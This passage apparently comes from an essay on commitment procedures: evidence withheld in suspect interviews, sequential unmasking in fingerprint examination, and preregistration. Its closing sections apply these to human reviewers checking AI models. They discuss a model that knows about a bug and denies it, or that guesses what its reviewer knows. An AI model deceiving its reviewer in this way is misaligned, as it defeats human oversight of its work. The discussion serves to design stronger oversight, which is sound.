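Almost all of the improvement came from believing honest people. Liars contradicted the evidence about three times as often when they faced an interviewer from either trained group, yet those interviewers caught only one more liar than the untrained group. The untrained interviewers had already caught most of the liars because they called 19 of the 26 suspects liars. Li and colleagues found no significant evidence that the extra contradictions explained the gain in accuracy, but with 13 suspects in each cell, the experiment may have been too small to detect such an effect.

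The technique depends on evidence that the suspect doesn't know about. *Police officers’ use of evidence to elicit admissions* explains that a suspect who learns what the investigator holds can construct a story consistent with it. A careful liar who guesses correctly can do the same. The liar in the debate theory is in a similar position when waiting to see which fact the honest player reveals. Disclosing the evidence late forces a lying suspect to commit to a story before learning what the evidence is.

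Asking suspects to repeat their account can't replace withholding evidence from them. In *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews*, Masip, Martínez and colleagues (2018) note that liars deliberately repeat the same story, so inconsistencies between interviews don't normally indicate deception. A consistent story may therefore show only that the speaker has a good memory. Inconsistencies become informative when the interviewer makes it hard to rely on repetition.

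Suspects can also refuse to commit to anything. Li and colleagues told their suspects not to stay silent or say "no comment", because no interview technique works on someone who won't talk. Real suspects may have a right to silence. These experiments also used invented crimes with low stakes. In Hartwig's, the researchers made sure that useful evidence existed, but an investigator with only a weak suspicion has no evidence to withhold.

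### Examiners who record the trace before the suspect's print

Fingerprint examiners usually want to get the right answer, but they can still mislead themselves. A print from a crime scene is often smudged or incomplete. The examiner marks its minutiae, which are mostly points where a ridge ends or splits, and compares them with a clear print from a known person. An examiner who sees both prints together can read details from the clear print into the smudged one, then take those details as evidence of a match.

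This happened after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, when the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. The first examiner had marked seven points on the crime-scene print and later reinterpreted five of them to fit Mayfield's. According to the inquiry into the error, examiners who had found up to ten similar points began finding others that weren't there. *Biased and Biasing* quotes a finding that the FBI laboratory paid more attention to the order of its work partly because of this inquiry.

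*Sequential Unmasking*, a 2008 letter to a forensic journal, proposed that examiners in DNA laboratories interpret and document the trace from the crime scene before they see the suspect's sample. They may still change their first interpretation afterwards, as long as they record what changed.

Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, argue that this is too permissive, because documenting a change makes bias easier to see but doesn't prevent it. They don't want to forbid changes either, since the suspect's sample can alert an examiner to a real oversight. Their version, linear sequential unmasking, has several possible limits:

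- Examiners may change only a certain proportion of the original analysis.
- They may add to the analysis but not delete anything.
- They record how confident they are in each part of the analysis before they see the sample. A later change to a confident judgment leads to a blind review by another examiner, or the laboratory forbids it.

The largest body of data on such changes comes from Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues' *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners’ markup between Analysis and Comparison* (2014). They gave 170 practising examiners 22 pairs of prints each. The software showed the crime-scene print alone until the examiner had marked it, then revealed the second print and recorded every change.

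In 90.3% of correct identifications, the examiner added or deleted minutiae after seeing the second print. Across all comparisons, examiners did this 79.5% of the time when the prints came from the same finger and 27% of the time when they didn't. Seeing a matching print evidently leads examiners to notice details they had missed or thought too unclear to mark. Some of the changes were probably real improvements, and examiners agreed with each other slightly more after making them. But a panel that reviewed a sample of the changes found a few features that nobody could have detected without the second print.

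Examiners made one false identification in 578 comparisons of prints from different fingers. The examiner responsible first marked 17 minutiae, then deleted 16, moved the other and added 13 after seeing the second print. The match was based almost entirely on the additions. Ten other examiners saw the same pair, and none called it a match. Ulery and colleagues attributed the error to careless work, since this examiner had kept none of the original minutiae in 16 of 22 comparisons.

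So the fixed order didn't prevent the error, but it left a record that made the error stand out. A warning whenever an examiner changed something would have been useless, because it would have flagged about 1,530 correct identifications along with the wrong one.

The same data suggest how the proposed limits might work. A rule against deletions would have kept the 16 original marks but allowed the 13 additions that produced the false match. A cap on changes would have stopped this examiner. But additions and deletions together averaged 29% of the original marks in correct identifications, so a cap of a quarter would also have blocked many of those. Reviewing every change to a confident judgment could take a lot of work, because in 72% of identifications examiners changed minutiae in areas they had marked as clear, meaning they were supposed to be certain of every detail there.

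Everybody in this study followed the fixed order, so the study can't show whether examiners would have made more errors without it. A direct test would give some examiners both prints at once and compare the false matches. There was only one false match in 578 comparisons here, so such a test would have to be very large or use much harder prints. Krane, Ford and colleagues (2009), in *Authors' Response*, agreed that more research was needed on how much expectations affect DNA interpretation, but thought it foolish to assume in the meantime that they have no effect. The case for the procedure therefore relies mostly on known errors, experiments on bias and how easy it is to change the order.

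One objection from practitioners is that some fingerprint experts prefer to go back and forth between the prints, because comparing them is how they come to understand an unclear mark. They can still do this after the first analysis if they follow a fixed order and document their changes, but a strict cap on changes might prevent it.

Others say that examiners need to know about the case to ask the right questions. Thompson, in *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?*, answers this by dividing the work between a case manager, who knows all the facts and decides what needs testing, and an examiner, who receives only what the test requires. This could be difficult in a small laboratory, where the same person may do both jobs. *Developing Effective Methods for Addressing Contextual Bias in Forensic Science* (2018) considers having a second examiner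 repeat the key judgments without seeing the potentially biasing information. The first examiner can then work as usual, but the key judgments have to be made twice.

Many examiners don't think they need these safeguards. *Cognitive Bias and Blindness* reports a survey of more than 400 forensic scientists in 21 countries. Most agreed that bias was a problem in their field, but few thought it affected them, and many believed that willpower could prevent it. Thompson argues that it can't, and the Mayfield case supports him, since the examiners made their error without trying to frame anyone.

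Sequential unmasking also doesn't address some causes of bias. An examiner who hasn't seen the suspect's print may still know that the suspect has confessed, or which side is paying, and experts tend to favour the side they think hired them. Dror and colleagues therefore treat it as one tool among several. It is meant for information that examiners will eventually need, while a case manager can withhold irrelevant information altogether.

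### Researchers who fix their analysis before the data

A researcher with a finished data set can choose among many reasonable analyses, and may sincerely prefer the one that gives an interesting result. Suppose a treatment does nothing, and each analysis has a 5% chance of wrongly finding an effect. A researcher who tries five independent analyses has a 23% chance of finding at least one false effect. In preregistration, researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the data, so readers can tell which analyses the researchers chose in advance.

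The experiment with the AI-simulated suspects shows how preregistration can restrain a conclusion. Li and colleagues had preregistered their design and six hypotheses, and they reported that the results fully supported one, partly supported four and didn't support the last. They had predicted that practising on AI suspects would improve accuracy, and it did compared with no training. The comparison with instructions alone narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055), but the difference was clear on truth-tellers alone (p = 0.008). Researchers who were free to rewrite their predictions could have presented the result for truth-tellers as their original prediction. Li and colleagues instead concluded that the advantage of practice over instructions was "not particularly robust".

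A registered report also commits the journal. Reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect data, and the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. The researchers then have much less reason to want a positive result.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

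The 96% figure is unlikely to represent all the research psychologists do. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies would need a 96% chance of detecting a real effect, and many psychology studies are too small for that. If half of the hypotheses were true, and studies detected 80% of real effects and gave false positives for 5% of the false hypotheses, about 43% of results would be positive. That is close to the figure for registered reports, though other assumptions could produce the same number.

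The comparison can't prove that committing to a plan caused the difference, because nobody assigned studies to the two formats at random. Researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they doubt, and many of the registered reports were attempts to repeat earlier studies, which may have attracted sceptics. Replications don't account for the whole gap, since only about half of the registered reports that weren't replications had positive results. But even a fair comparison of the two formats wouldn't show which part of the process mattered. Fewer positive results could come from researchers sticking to their planned analyses, from journals publishing negative results that would otherwise have gone unpublished, or from both.

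A preregistered plan is also a weak commitment if nobody checks it. *Comparing Dream to Reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 preregistered studies in *Psychological Science* with their plans. Only two had followed the plan completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed all its deviations and nine disclosed none. Some deviations may have been sensible, because a planned test can turn out to be wrong for the data. But a reader who sees a preregistration badge and doesn't open the plan will assume that the researchers followed it. Ulery and colleagues' software automatically recorded every change to a fingerprint, whereas readers of a preregistered study usually have to compare it with the plan themselves.

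### Committing without having to defend a conclusion

A fingerprint examiner who marks seven points on a smudge before seeing the suspect's print has no verdict to protect when the print arrives, because the same points can support a match or rule one out. Researchers do state a hypothesis, but their preregistered plan commits them to testing it. They can report that the hypothesis failed and, in a registered report, still get published. By contrast, an AI debater that has committed to "the program is correct" loses if it reports evidence against that answer.

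Suspects have a conclusion to defend, but guilty and innocent people both say they didn't do it, so the interviewer learns almost nothing from that claim. Interviewers catch liars through the rest of the account, such as where they went and what they touched, which suspects have to supply before they know which parts the interviewer can check. As in a debate over a yes-or-no question, the commitment that matters is to the supporting claims.

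A reviewer who has already tried two payments with the same timestamp could use the interview technique by keeping the result to herself and asking the model what the program does in that case. If the model knows about the bug and denies it, she has caught it in a false statement. But none of the interview experiments tested whether an AI with something to hide behaves like a human suspect. Li and colleagues built AI suspects that denied and omitted things until they faced strong evidence, because the researchers had given them rules based on how human liars behave. A model without such rules might admit whatever it expected the reviewer to find.

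The reviewer would also need to know something that the model doesn't expect her to know. This is difficult if the model has read the same code and records and can work out which tests a reviewer would probably run. Cross-examining an earlier copy of the model only partly solves the problem, since the copy may still be able to guess what she knows.

The forensic procedure would be easier to copy, because it constrains the judge and doesn't depend on how the AI behaves. A reviewer could write down what she thinks each function does before reading the model's explanation. The closest evidence isn't very encouraging, since the freelancers in the study by Recchia and colleagues still deferred to GPT-4 after answering first. But they had recorded only a guess about the conclusion, often on a subject they knew nothing about, whereas a fingerprint examiner records detailed observations that somebody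 can later compare with the final report.
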